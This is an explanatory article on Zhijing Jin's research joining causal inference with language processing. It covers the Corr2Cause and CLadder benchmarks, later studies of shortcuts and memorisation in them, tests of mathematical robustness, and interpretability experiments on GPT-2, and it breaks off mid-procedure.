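# Zhijing Jin's research on causal inference in natural language processing

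## Why join causal inference and language processing

Causal inference is the part of statistics and computer science concerned with telling causes from correlations. Researchers use it to determine, for example, whether a drug cures patients or the patients who took it just happened to recover. Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds systems for handling human language, from translation programs to the large language models behind chatbots. The two fields developed mostly separately. Zhijing Jin, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, works on combining them in research called "causal NLP".

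Jin wrote her doctorate under Bernhard Schölkopf, who studies causality and machine learning at the Max Planck Institute, and Mrinmaya Sachan, who studies language processing at ETH Zürich. She completed her thesis, *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, at the University of Tübingen in December 2024 and released it as a preprint the following April (Jin, 2025). She is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, a research scientist at the Max Planck Institute and a faculty member of the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, appointed her to one of its AI chairs in 2025. She also directs the Jinesis AI Lab, which opened at the University of Toronto in December 2024 and now has more than 50 members.

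### Causes, correlations and kidney stones

In 1986 British doctors published a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Treatment A was open surgery, and treatment B removed the stone through a small puncture. Each group had 350 patients.

| | Treatment A succeeded | Treatment B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 93% (81 of 87) | 87% (234 of 270) |
| Large stones | 73% (192 of 263) | 69% (55 of 80) |
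| All patients | 78% (273 of 350) | 83% (289 of 350) |

Treatment B looks better overall, but treatment A did better for both small and large stones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because doctors mostly gave A to patients with large stones, which are harder to treat by either method. Three quarters of the A patients had large stones, compared with fewer than a quarter of the B patients, so the overall rates compare harder cases with easier ones.

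A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow from one to another means that the first directly causes the second. In the kidney stone example, arrows run from stone size to treatment (doctors chose the treatment by size), from stone size to recovery, and from treatment to recovery. Stone size is a confounder, which is a common cause of two variables and can make them correlate even if neither affects the other.

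What a patient or a health service wants to know is how many people would recover if everyone received A, and how many if everyone received B. Causal researchers write this with the do-operator. An intervention, do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside, as opposed to observing that it has that value. On the graph, an intervention on treatment deletes the arrow from stone size to treatment, because the size of the stone no longer has any say in who gets what. The doctors never ran that experiment, but when stone size is the only confounder, their records are enough to work out the result:

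P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

Here X is the treatment, Y is recovery and Z is stone size. The formula averages a treatment's success rates for small and large stones, weighting each rate by that size's share of all 700 patients. Small stones make up 51% (357 patients) and large ones 49% (343). For A this gives 0.51 × 0.93 + 0.49 × 0.73, or about 83%. For B it gives 0.51 × 0.87 + 0.49 × 0.69, or about 78%, so the ranking reverses and A is ahead.

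The misleading overall rates come from the same sum, except that the last factor is P(Z = z | X = x) instead of P(Z = z). This weights each treatment's rates by the mix of stones among its own patients.

This method, called backdoor adjustment, estimates an effect by comparing cases within each level of the confounders and averaging over those levels. The name refers to paths in the graph that start from the treatment along an arrow pointing into it. The path from treatment back to stone size and on to recovery is a backdoor path. It carries correlation that does not come from the treatment's effect, and holding stone size fixed blocks this path. In general, a set of variables is sufficient for adjustment if it blocks every backdoor path and contains nothing that the treatment affects.

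To see why the second half of that rule matters, suppose the rows of the table had stood for a patient's blood pressure *after* treatment, with the same numbers in every cell. The treatment would then act partly through blood pressure, and averaging within blood pressure levels would remove part of the effect under study. If there were no confounders, the overall rates would be the right ones to compare, and B would be the better treatment. The numbers are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing which variable causes which, and the graph records that knowledge.

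Adjustment can also create a correlation between two unrelated variables if it holds fixed a collider, which is a common effect of both. Suppose that novelty and clear writing are unrelated among the papers submitted to a journal, and that the editors accept any paper that is novel, clear or both. Of 100 submissions, 25 are novel and clear, 25 only novel, 25 only clear and 25 neither. The editors reject the last 25. Among the accepted papers, half of the clear ones are novel (25 of 50), while all of the unclear ones are (25 of 25). A researcher who looked only at published papers could wrongly conclude that novel ideas make writing less clear. Acceptance is the collider, and looking only at accepted papers holds it fixed. This is a risk for anyone who works with text, since somebody selected what went into most text collections.

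Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, orders causal questions into three rungs, which he calls the ladder of causation:

- Association concerns what goes with what. Do patients on B recover more often than patients on A? They do, 83% against 78%.
- Intervention concerns what would happen under a deliberate change. How many would recover if everyone received A? About 83%.
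- A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had something been different, given what did happen. Would this patient, whose large stone B failed to remove, have recovered with A?

Each rung requires more than the one below it, and the failed patient shows how much more the top rung can require. Out of 100 patients with large stones, A would cure about 73 and B about 69, which leaves 31 for whom B fails. A would cure only 4 of those 31 if it works for everyone B would cure, but it would cure all 31 if its failures are all among the patients B would cure. The table is consistent with either extreme, and the results of a perfect randomized experiment would be too, because nobody ever sees the same patient under both treatments. To narrow the range, a researcher has to assume something about how treatment and patient together produce the outcome.

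### What changes when the data are text

Unlike kidney-stone records, a forum post or medical note has no columns, and its wording can hold thousands of features, any of which may be a cause, an effect or a confounder. The standard account of the consequences is *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Feder, Keith and eleven others (2022), not including Jin. It gathered work that had been scattered over several disciplines, without shared definitions or test data, and divided it into causal inference that uses text as evidence and language processing that borrows causal ideas.

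To illustrate effect estimation, Feder and colleagues use an online forum where users can show a male or a female icon. Posts under the female icon get fewer likes. The icon may be the reason, but people who choose different icons may also write about different topics or in a different tone, and readers may be reacting to that. In that case, the text of the post contains the confounders. Backdoor adjustment requires comparing posts that say the same thing under different icons, but no two posts are quite the same. The analyst therefore has to reduce each post to a few properties and hope that they keep everything relevant to both the icon and the likes. But if the properties are so detailed that they nearly reveal which icon the writer chose, hardly any comparable pairs remain.

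Text can also be the treatment, as when a company wants to know whether politer wording gets a complaint answered sooner. Polite complaints may also be shorter or concern different products, and the reader sees the whole message at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of politeness. When text is the outcome, as in a study of whether the icon changes the tone of the replies, the researcher has to decide how to measure tone. If the researcher chooses the measure after reading the same replies used to estimate the effect, the measure may reflect accidents of that sample. One remedy is to split the data, choosing the measure on one part and estimating the effect on the other.

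The other half of the survey covers how causal inference can help language processing. Its example is a program that reads doctors' notes and predicts a diagnosis. The notes come from several hospitals, which differ in how common the disease is and in how their staff format a page. The program does well on notes from those hospitals but badly on notes from new ones, and it turns out to rely on formatting marks. The hospital is a confounder because it affects both the formatting and the frequency of the disease. This makes the two correlate, and the program has learned that correlation.

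One repair is to add training examples that change a single attribute and leave the rest of the text alone, so that the program learns which changes should affect its predictions. Another is to penalise a program whose predictions depend on the hospital. The same reasoning applies to fairness, where researchers ask whether a prediction would have been different if the person's gender had been different. It also applies to interpretability, where researchers can test whether a model relies on a concept by changing that concept and checking whether the output changes.

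### Teaching causality to language researchers

At EMNLP 2022, one of the main language processing conferences, Jin gave the CausalNLP tutorial with Amir Feder, the survey's lead author, and Kun Zhang, a specialist in causal discovery. They explained how to estimate causal effects and introduced causal discovery to an audience that mostly knew neither, then went through language problems from a causal point of view.

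Causal discovery means working out which causal graphs are compatible with a set of observed correlations and independences. Suppose A and C correlate, but the correlation vanishes once B is held fixed. A may cause B, which causes C; C may cause B, which causes A; or B may cause both A and C. The pattern rules out a graph in which B is only a common effect of A and C, because A and C would then be independent and become dependent only when B is held fixed. Correlations therefore narrow down the possible graphs, but often leave more than one.

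Jin gave the opening keynote at the sixth BlackboxNLP workshop, a 2023 meeting in Singapore on interpreting neural networks. Her title, "Causal NLP: A Path towards Opening the Black Box of NLP", presents causal methods as a way to find out why a language system behaves as it does. The following year, she and Garrido gave a tutorial on causality for large language models at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Causality for Large Language Models* (Jin and Garrido, 2024) covered the basics of both fields and three paradigms for research that uses causality to improve these models' performance, interpretability and robustness. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio joined the panel.

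Many researchers besides Jin also moved from text classifiers to general-purpose models. A 2025 survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues, *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration*, covers the models' reasoning ability, fairness, safety, explainability, and handling of several kinds of input, such as images along with text.

Jin has also been active in workshops on causality. At the *First Workshop on Causal Inference & NLP* in 2021, she and four co-authors presented a study that used social media data to investigate the causes of American COVID policies. She helped to organise the Causal Representation Learning workshop at NeurIPS 2024, according to the University of Toronto's page on Jin. Researchers in that field try to learn the variables that a causal graph could connect from raw data such as pixels or words. She was also a panellist at another workshop of the same conference,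 Causality and Large Models. Its organisers sought work on whether large models can reason causally, how causal ideas can improve the models, how the models can help with causal inference, and how to understand and control their internal workings (NeurIPS, 2024).

### Jin's argument

Jin begins her thesis with decision-making, arguing that models need causal reasoning before people can trust them to make or support decisions. Making a decision means intervening, and a system that had learned only the recovery rate associated with each treatment would recommend treatment B for every kidney stone. Jin told the University of Toronto's *New faculty spotlight* that her research aims for responsible AI that "knows the consequences to their actions".

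*Large Language Models and Causality*, an overview of the research programme by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, distinguishes knowledge-based causal reasoning from formal causal reasoning. Someone who says that the ground is wet because it rained is using the first kind, recalling a familiar cause and effect. Formal causal reasoning applies rules that hold whatever the variables stand for, so the adjustment formula works just as well for a made-up disease and a drug with a nonsense name. A language model has read about rain and wet ground many times, so a correct answer about them does not show whether it can reason or has merely seen the answer. Jin therefore built two benchmarks of formal causal reasoning, Corr2Cause for causal discovery and CLadder for questions from all three rungs of the ladder.

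In the closing chapter of her thesis, Jin turns from the reasoning that models do to the models themselves, and treats interpretability as a form of causal discovery. The Max Planck Institute puts the underlying question as "what affects the model to change in what way?" Explaining an output means finding the causal graph that leads to it, with features of the input, internal parts of the network and the final answer as variables. Unlike doctors, researchers can rerun a model on an altered input, or overwrite a value inside the network and leave everything else unchanged, so they can carry out the do-operator on a computer.

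Robustness is the ability to keep giving good answers when the input changes in ways that should not matter, or when it comes from a new source. On Jin's account, a model is robust when the mechanism it has learned matches the desired one. In the abstract of a Harvard talk, *Causal Inference for Robust, Reliable, and Responsible NLP*, she describes this as comparing how people decide with how the model decides. For example, a person who understands a word problem about sharing apples bases the answer on the numbers and the operation, so swapping the apples for pears changes nothing, while changing the numbers changes the answer by a definite amount. A model with the same mechanism would respond in the same way to both changes. If its answer shifts with the fruit, it has learned some other mechanism, even if it scores well on the original problems. For Jin, high accuracy on familiar data is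 therefore weak evidence of robustness, because two different mechanisms can give the same answers on an entire test set.

Another proposal in that talk is to match the direction in which a model learns to the direction in which its data arose. A translator reads a sentence and produces its translation, so the original is the cause and the translation is the effect. A model can learn in either direction from the same pairs of sentences. Predicting the translation from the original is causal learning, because the model predicts an effect from its cause, and predicting the original from the translation is anticausal learning.

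Jin also wanted from the start to apply causality and language processing together to social questions, such as how policies, public opinion and the media affect one another. In her doctoral project description for ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, she set this as one of two goals, along with improving language models with causal theory.

The thesis has four parts. The first tests whether language models can reason about causes, and the second uses causal methods to examine how models behave and what happens inside them. The third covers causal and anticausal learning. The fourth uses text as evidence in causal studies of society, examining what drives political decisions and how much a scientific paper influences later work.

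## Testing whether language models can reason about causes

By 2023 language models could answer many questions about cause and effect, but researchers disagreed about how the models did it. Matej Zečević and colleagues called them "causal parrots" that repeat causal statements from their training text. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues were more optimistic and reported accuracies as high as 97% and 92% on causal tasks. Jin argues in her thesis that those tasks mostly test recalled knowledge rather than formal causal reasoning.

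Recalled knowledge is still useful. A model that reliably recalls how doctors choose treatments could supply the causal graph that the kidney stone problem requires. But recall doesn't help with a new drug or policy whose effects nobody has written down yet. Those cases require formal causal reasoning, which both of Jin's benchmarks test.

### Corr2Cause

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses questions about variables called A, B, C and so on instead of real things. Each question lists the correlations and independences among the variables, then proposes a causal hypothesis. The model has to determine whether the hypothesis follows.

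To build the questions, Jin's team generated every distinct causal graph without loops on two to six variables, 6,325 in all. For each graph, a program worked out which variables are independent and which become independent once others are held fixed. It then grouped graphs that imply the same independences into Markov equivalence classes. This produced 2,376 classes, averaging between two and three graphs each.

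A hypothesis counts as valid only if it holds in every graph of its group, because the correlations don't show which of those graphs produced them.

Suppose there are three variables, and A and B each correlate with C but not with each other. If C caused A, then A and B would correlate too, either because C caused both or because B affected A through C. The same argument rules out C causing B. Only one graph remains, with arrows from A and B into the collider C, so "A directly causes C" is valid. Now suppose there are only two variables, A and B, and they correlate. Either could be the cause of the other, so neither hypothesis is valid. (Each question states that there are no hidden variables, which excludes an unseen confounder.)

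The benchmark has 207,972 questions, and the hypothesis is valid in 18.6% of them. A model that always answered "invalid" would be right on about 85% of the test questions, so Jin and colleagues use the F1 score instead of accuracy. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's "valid" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of valid hypotheses that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

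GPT-4 had a precision of 20.9% and a recall of 47.7%, for an F1 of 29.1, compared with 20.4 for uniform guessing. That small margin overstates GPT-4's ability, because GPT-3 Curie, an older model, scored 26.4 by answering "valid" every time. The highest score among the seventeen models was 33.4, from a version of BART, a much smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

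Jin and colleagues fine-tuned models, meaning they trained them further on more than 200,000 examples of the task. The best, a version of RoBERTa-Large, reached an F1 of 94.7, but it depended heavily on particular phrases and letters. Its score fell to 55.5 when the researchers reworded the hypotheses, and to 67.9 when they kept the original wording but renamed A, B and C as Z, Y and X. Neither change affects the logic of the questions, so a model that had learned the rules would have lost almost nothing.

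They therefore recommended the benchmark for models that had not seen its data and advised anyone testing a fine-tuned model to use the altered questions as well.

### CLadder

CLadder, which Jin and ten co-authors presented at NeurIPS 2023, gives the model a causal graph in each question and asks it to work out what follows. It contains 10,112 yes-or-no questions: 3,160 about association, 3,160 about intervention and 3,792 about counterfactuals.

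One question states that talent and hard work both directly affect admission to elite institutions, and that the two have a correlation of −0.66 among admitted students. Does talent affect being hard-working? The answer is no, because admission is a collider and looking only at admitted students creates the correlation.

Most questions also require arithmetic. They give a few probabilities, such as the recovery rate among patients with small kidney stones, and ask whether a treatment would raise the chance of recovery. A program that Jin modelled on Pearl's idea of a "causal inference engine" computes the answers. It takes a graph, a query and the available probabilities, then derives and evaluates a formula that expresses the query in terms of those probabilities. For an intervention, it uses rules such as backdoor adjustment to remove the do-operator. The graphs have only three or four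 variables, each with two values, because Jin wanted to test causal reasoning more than calculation.

The same graph can appear with three kinds of story. Commonsense stories come mostly from textbooks and papers on causal inference. Anti-commonsense stories replace a variable with an absurd one, so a treatment might affect someone's ear shape. Nonsense stories use invented words such as "zory" and "qixy". A model that only recalls familiar causes and effects should do well on the commonsense stories and fail on the other two kinds.

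GPT-4 answered 62.0% of the questions correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was similar on all three kinds of story (62.3% on commonsense, 60.5% on anti-commonsense and 63.1% on nonsense), so familiar facts contributed little to its performance.

Jin then tried a prompt called CausalCoT, which takes the model through the engine's work in six steps:

1. Identify the causal graph.
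2. Decide what type of query the question contains.
3. Write the query in symbols.
4. Collect the probabilities given in the text.
5. Derive a formula that answers the query from those probabilities.
6. Calculate the answer.

This raised GPT-4's accuracy by 8.37 points to 70.4%, but the gain was very uneven.

| | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.0% | 62.8% | 60.6% | 62.0% |
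| GPT-4 with CausalCoT | 83.4% | 67.5% | 62.1% | 70.4% |

The prompt helped most with association, which needs ordinary probability, and hardly at all with counterfactuals. Jin's error analysis helps explain why. GPT-4 identified nearly all the arrows in the graph and got 99% of the arithmetic right, but it struggled with every step in between. It often misidentified the type of query, especially with counterfactuals, and made many errors when collecting probabilities from the text. It derived the correct formula only 53% of the time. Jin concluded that language models "may still be far from reasoning reliably about causality".

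### High scores and shortcuts

Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, do far better than those earlier results. Vamosi (2026), in *CRAwDAD*, tested two open 32-billion-parameter models on all of CLadder. A version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0% and Qwen3 scored 84.2%. When the two models debated the questions on which they disagreed, their scores rose to 87.5% and 89.4%.

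Larger commercial models score above 90% without a partner. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, used CLadder's public software to generate 9,866 new questions, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on answered 94.7% of them correctly. It also scored at least 94% on the original nonsense and anti-commonsense questions, so memorised facts about the world cannot explain its success. But Clarke and colleagues suspect that the models have memorised patterns in the questions the software generates.

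The question about talent and hard work shows one such pattern. In CLadder, the answer to this type of question is always no if it is worded "does X affect Y" and always yes if it is worded as whether X does *not* affect Y, regardless of the correlation in the text. In many questions about the effect of a treatment, the first two probabilities are the rates of the outcome with and without the treatment. Comparing them nearly always gives the right answer, even if the question lists five more probabilities.

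To test how well such patterns predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. It reached 87% using only surface features, such as the length of the question, the presence of certain words and whether the first probability is larger than the second.

Language models also learn the patterns quickly. Four open models started with accuracy between 52% and 64%. All four, including one with only three billion parameters, passed 80% after fine-tuning on 2,000 CLadder questions and 94% after 16,000. CLadder has been public since 2023 and widely copied, so newer commercial models may well have trained on it, and nobody outside the companies can check. Jin and colleagues had recommended Corr2Cause only for models that had not seen its data, and it is no longer clear that newer models meet that condition for CLadder.

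Clarke and colleagues also deleted information that formal causal reasoning needs. Removing the causal graph, the background or both lowered five frontier models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, which makes the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

This proves that a model can answer many CLadder questions without formal causal reasoning, but models may still have used it on the complete questions. A model that guesses only when it cannot calculate the answer would produce similar scores. The deletion tests used commonsense stories, so a model could often have filled in the missing information from general knowledge. Some causal questions also do not need the graph. If there is no confounder, for instance, the observed difference between treated and untreated patients is already the effect.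 Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, generated intervention and counterfactual questions at random and found that a calculation from a lower rung was enough to answer 58% of them.

On one type of counterfactual question, where the outcome follows from the causes with certainty, the random forest scored 49%, no better than chance. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94% on the same questions. The patterns that Clarke and colleagues gave the forest cannot explain GPT-5.5's score, though the model may have learned subtler ones.

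In an earlier study in 2024, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues searched a range of benchmarks for surface features that predict the answers. They found CLadder among the least open to shortcuts, according to Clarke and colleagues' summary. The two studies may disagree because they used different features, since even shortcuts that are easy to exploit can be hard to find without knowing where to look. Clarke and colleagues had studied how CLadder's software generates questions and chose their features to match. When they replaced most of those features with a general-purpose numerical summary of the text, the forest's accuracy dropped from 87% to 76%.

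CLadder also contains faulty questions. Dai and colleagues checked a sample of 50 and found 8 with missing information, ambiguous wording or a wrong answer. This may partly explain why a human expert scored only 82% on another sample of 50 in Jin's study. If the rate is similar across the benchmark, a model that scores 95% must be matching the answer key on most of the faulty questions too. It may be good at guessing the intended question, or it may have learned patterns in the software's output.

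### The CounterBench result

Clarke and colleagues also tested commercial models on *CounterBench*, for which Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,200 counterfactual questions about events with nonsense names. A simple question describes a chain in which X causes V1, V1 causes V2 and so on up to Y, then asks whether Y would occur without X. Two doctoral students who knew causal inference averaged 98% on a sample of 200 questions. The commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Clarke and colleagues conclude that skill on CLadder does not generalize.

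That conclusion is too strong, because Clarke and colleagues asked the models for one-word answers, and scores on CounterBench depend heavily on the prompt. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 52.8% with a plain prompt and 75.8% with CausalCoT. It scored 89.4% with their own procedure, which has the model work out what actually happened, apply the hypothetical change, trace its consequences and check the result. In Dai and colleagues' tests, even Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 67.6%, and GPT-5.5 is very unlikely to be less capable than that.

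The prompt may not fully explain the scores, since GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% even with reasoning switched on. Another possible reason is the wording of the questions, which Dai and colleagues class as ambiguous. "X causes V1" does not specify whether V1 could happen without X. A model that always takes the cautious reading might give the same answer every time, which would score 50% because half the correct answers are yes and half are no. Chen and colleagues saw several older models score exactly 50% by repeating one answer.

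Clarke and colleagues' comparisons also count against their explanation. Their random forest scored 79% on CounterBench, and the four open models, which had scored at chance, reached between 59% and 72% after fine-tuning on 4,000 CLadder questions. Learning CLadder's patterns evidently helps on CounterBench. If commercial models scored high on CLadder because they had learned the same patterns, they should have improved on CounterBench too, but they did not.

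A high CLadder score is no longer good evidence that a model can reason formally about causes, nor are the CounterBench scores good evidence that it can't. Clarke and colleagues suggest that designers of future benchmarks keep their question-writing software private, or at least report how well a simple classifier does on the same questions.

### Does training on causal problems generalize?

Other researchers have asked whether training on causal problems teaches a model anything it can use elsewhere. For *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) wrote pairs of similar questions with opposite answers, then put one of each pair in the training data and the other in the test. In one pair, the answer to "Do rising umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon?" is no, while the answer to "Does the monsoon cause both to rise?" is yes. A model that has learned only superficially, and answers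 by resemblance to its training questions, will get the test questions wrong.

Wang and colleagues found that models trained only on the answers did poorly. Training on the intermediate reasoning steps helped, but the gains were fragile. Irrelevant text placed before the reasoning did more harm to models that wrote out their steps than to models that had learned to answer without writing them.

Dai and colleagues tested for transfer more broadly. Their software, UniCo, generates 18 types of question covering all three rungs, written in symbols, code or ordinary prose. It also limits the share of questions that a lower-rung calculation can answer. They fine-tuned small models on about 67,000 of these questions and tested them on seven benchmarks from other researchers. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on CDCR, a training set another team made from CLadder questions. The table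 gives the scores of Qwen3-4B.

| Training data | CLadder | Corr2Cause | CounterBench | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 32.3 | 67.6 | 58.4 |
| CDCR | 82.0 | 31.8 | 70.4 | 53.6 |
| UniCo | 79.0 | 47.7 | 73.2 | 68.1 |

Training on CLadder questions produced the best CLadder score but lowered the model's average across benchmarks. With UniCo's more varied questions, the model scored three points lower on CLadder but improved on every other benchmark. The gain on Corr2Cause is the most persuasive because Corr2Cause requires the model to infer the causal graph, which UniCo's questions supply. The trained model scored 47.7 there, ahead of the 34.5 scored by the untrained Qwen3-32B, which is eight times its size. That is still far from mastery, and Corr2Cause questions require long reasoning even from strong models. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025), DeepSeek-R1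 used about 8,000 tokens, or word fragments, per question.

The training method also matters. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used graphs with ten variables to compare training a model to state the answer directly with reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote out its reasoning and earned a reward when its final probabilities were right. They trained each model on one rung of the ladder and tested it on all three. In models with at least seven billion parameters, reinforcement learning carried over better to the other rungs and reduced errors such as confusing an intervention with an observation.

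Reinforcement learning failed with three-billion-parameter models. At first their outputs included attempts at reasoning, which seldom succeeded, but during training the models began to state an answer without any reasoning. Lu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training improves causal reasoning only in models that can already do some of it. When both the training and the test used counterfactuals, even the larger models did worse with reinforcement learning than with direct training.

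Small models can improve with a different kind of training. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write small simulated worlds as computer programs, with up to ten variables, and ran the programs to get the correct answers. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions, starting with the simplest worlds. The model has to predict every variable after an intervention or under a counterfactual, so it can rarely succeed by guessing. Its accuracy rose from 14.7% to 39.2% on new worlds with nonsense names, and from 18.3% to 31.1% on medical worlds, which it had never trained on.

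Astorga and colleagues gave the same test to GPT-5.5, which scored 44.7% on the nonsense worlds and 60.9% on the medical ones. These scores are not directly comparable with its score of 94.7% on CLadder, where random guessing is right half the time and the graphs are much smaller. But the worlds were new, so GPT-5.5 could not have memorised their answers, and it did clearly better when the variables had familiar names.

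## Using causal methods to examine how models work

Researchers can rerun a language model with one thing changed and everything else the same, so they have no confounder to adjust for, and any difference in the output is an effect of the change. Jin describes two versions of this experiment in her thesis. Researchers change the input in behavioral interpretability and something inside the network in intrinsic interpretability.

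### Robustness and sensitivity in mathematics

A model that solves a word problem may have done the arithmetic, or it may have reacted to a familiar phrase or number. *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) uses a causal graph to tell these apart. The graph's main variables are the wording of the problem, the operation it calls for (such as addition), the numbers, the correct result and the model's answer.

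In the causal graph of a math problem, arrows run from the operation and the numbers to the correct result. Ideally, the only arrow into the model's answer comes from the correct result, so that the answer changes when, and only when, the correct result does. But there may also be unwanted arrows to the answer directly from the wording or the numbers. For example, a model may get 100 + 100 right partly because the number 100 appeared so often in its training data.

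The total effect of one variable on another runs along every directed path between them. The direct effect is the part that runs along a single arrow from one to the other, without passing through any other variable. New numbers usually change the correct result as well, so they reveal the total effect of the numbers. To isolate the direct effect, Stolfo and colleagues chose new numbers that leave the correct result as it was:

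Total effect = average of δ(P, P′) over new numbers n′

Direct effect = average of δ(P, P′) over new numbers n′ that give the same correct result

P is the model's probabilities for the possible answers before the intervention do(N = n′), and P′ is its probabilities after. In the simplest version, δ is 1 if the model's most probable answer changes and 0 if it does not. An effect of 0.3 means 30% of the interventions changed the answer.

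Suppose the original problem is about a school with 13 buildings of 10 classrooms each, or 130 classrooms in total. The table shows four interventions on this problem, adapted from examples in the paper.

| What changes | New problem | Correct result | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 65 buildings with 2 classrooms each | 130 | Direct effect of the numbers |
| Numbers and result | 12 buildings with 5 classrooms each | 60 | Total effect of the numbers |
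| Wording only | A ride costs 13 tickets, and 10 friends want to go | 130 | Direct effect of the wording |
| Wording, operation and result | Jovana has 13 pounds of shells and adds 10 more | 23 | Total effect of the text |

A model should be both robust, ignoring changes that do not matter, and sensitive, responding to those that do. Robustness gives it low direct effects, and sensitivity gives it high total effects. Neither property is enough alone, because a model that always gave the same answer would be perfectly robust, with both effects at zero, and a model that guessed at random would look very sensitive, since its answer would change nearly every time. A model that reasons well has total effects much larger than its direct effects.

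Stolfo and colleagues tested thirteen GPT models, from a reduced version of GPT-2 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 Davinci, on 437 problem templates with two numbers. Among models without instruction tuning (extra training on following instructions), larger ones responded more to a change in the correct result, but their top answer changed almost as often when the result stayed the same. In contrast, the difference between the total and direct effects for Davinci-003, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, was 84% for numbers and 76% for text.

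Robustness did not rise steadily with model size. In a further test on LLaMA models, the seven-billion-parameter version had a gap of 9.0% for numbers, compared with 5.2% for GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. When Stolfo and colleagues looked at the correct result's probability instead of the model's top answer, GPT-NeoX's total effect was 1,000 times its direct effect, so the model was shifting probability towards the right result without giving stable answers.

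Davinci's success was also limited to simple problems. With three numbers instead of two, the direct effect of the numbers on Davinci-003 rose from 17% to 87%, so it nearly always changed its answer when it should have kept it. But the models had to give the result as the next word, without showing any working, so the finding is weak evidence about newer reasoning models.

The experiment also could not show why Davinci did better. Stolfo and colleagues could intervene on the problems but not on how OpenAI had trained its models, and Davinci differed from the others in both size and training. When they compared LLaMA 7B with Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of the same model, the gap only changed from 9.0% to 9.5%, so this kind of instruction tuning is evidently not enough to produce Davinci's improvement.

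### Newer tests of mathematical robustness

Many later tests simply measure how far accuracy falls when a problem changes. A common starting point is GSM-Symbolic, which varies the names and numbers in 100 grade-school math problems from the popular GSM8K benchmark. GSM-Symbolic found that adding a single clause to a problem could cut accuracy by up to 65%.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tests models on the same 100 problems under seven kinds of change at increasing strengths. Distracting context made only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapse. Models did much worse when the premise was impossible and they should have declined to answer. In Stolfo and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of sensitivity, because the models did not change their response when the correct one changed.

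Changes in presentation now have little effect on how well the strongest models perform. In the *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), which applies 13 transformations to mathematical problems, the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by only 3% and 8% on average. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did fairly well when words were substituted but lost much more accuracy when the text itself was distorted, with some falling to 0% on certain distortions.

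Letting a model write a program to do the calculation does not necessarily help. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), a code-writing method was the least robust on GSM-Symbolic. If the model misreads the problem, its program can run correctly and still solve the wrong problem.

A fall in accuracy is easier to measure than total and direct effects but harder to interpret. A model that fails after the numbers change may be repeating a memorized answer, which shows a lack of sensitivity, or mishandling unfamiliar numbers, which shows a lack of robustness. Comparing its answers before and after the change would show which.

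### How a model chooses between memory and context

Stolfo and colleagues studied only the model's inputs and outputs. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) looked inside the model to study how it arrives at an answer when a prompt contradicts a fact it has learned. One of their prompts is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model continues with "Apple" if it recalls the fact and "Google" if it copies from the prompt. Neither answer is simply wrong, since the prompt begins with "Redefine". The paper calls "Google" the counterfactual answer, a looser use of the word than Pearl's.

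They worked mainly with GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of 768 numbers called the residual stream. In each layer, an attention block with 12 "heads" adds information from earlier tokens to this list, then a block called an MLP processes each position separately and adds its result. After the last layer, a matrix converts the list at the final position into a score, or logit, for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens.

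Logit inspection applies that last conversion early:

1. Run the prompt and record what one head or block adds to the residual stream at the final position.
2. Convert that addition into scores with the final matrix.
3. Subtract the score for "Apple" from the score for "Google". A positive number means that the component favours copying, and a negative one means that it favours the fact.

GPT-2 copied the false answer in 96% of 10,000 prompts. The first five layers contributed almost nothing to the competition, and attention blocks mattered more than MLPs. A few heads in layers 7, 9 and 10 strongly favoured copying. Head 7 of layer 10 and head 10 of layer 11 (counting from zero) accounted for about 70% of the contributions against copying.

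The copying heads read from the word "Google", as Ortu and colleagues had expected. The two opposing heads mostly read from it too, and they lowered the score of "Google" rather than raising the score of "Apple".

Logit inspection shows only what a head adds directly to the final scores. It misses any influence the head has through later layers, and it involves no intervention. For that, Ortu and colleagues used attention modification:

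1. Choose the heads to alter, here the two that oppose copying.
2. Find the weight that sets how strongly each head reads "Google" when predicting the next word, and multiply it by five.
3. Leave every other attention weight in those heads alone, let the rest of the network run, and see which answer wins.
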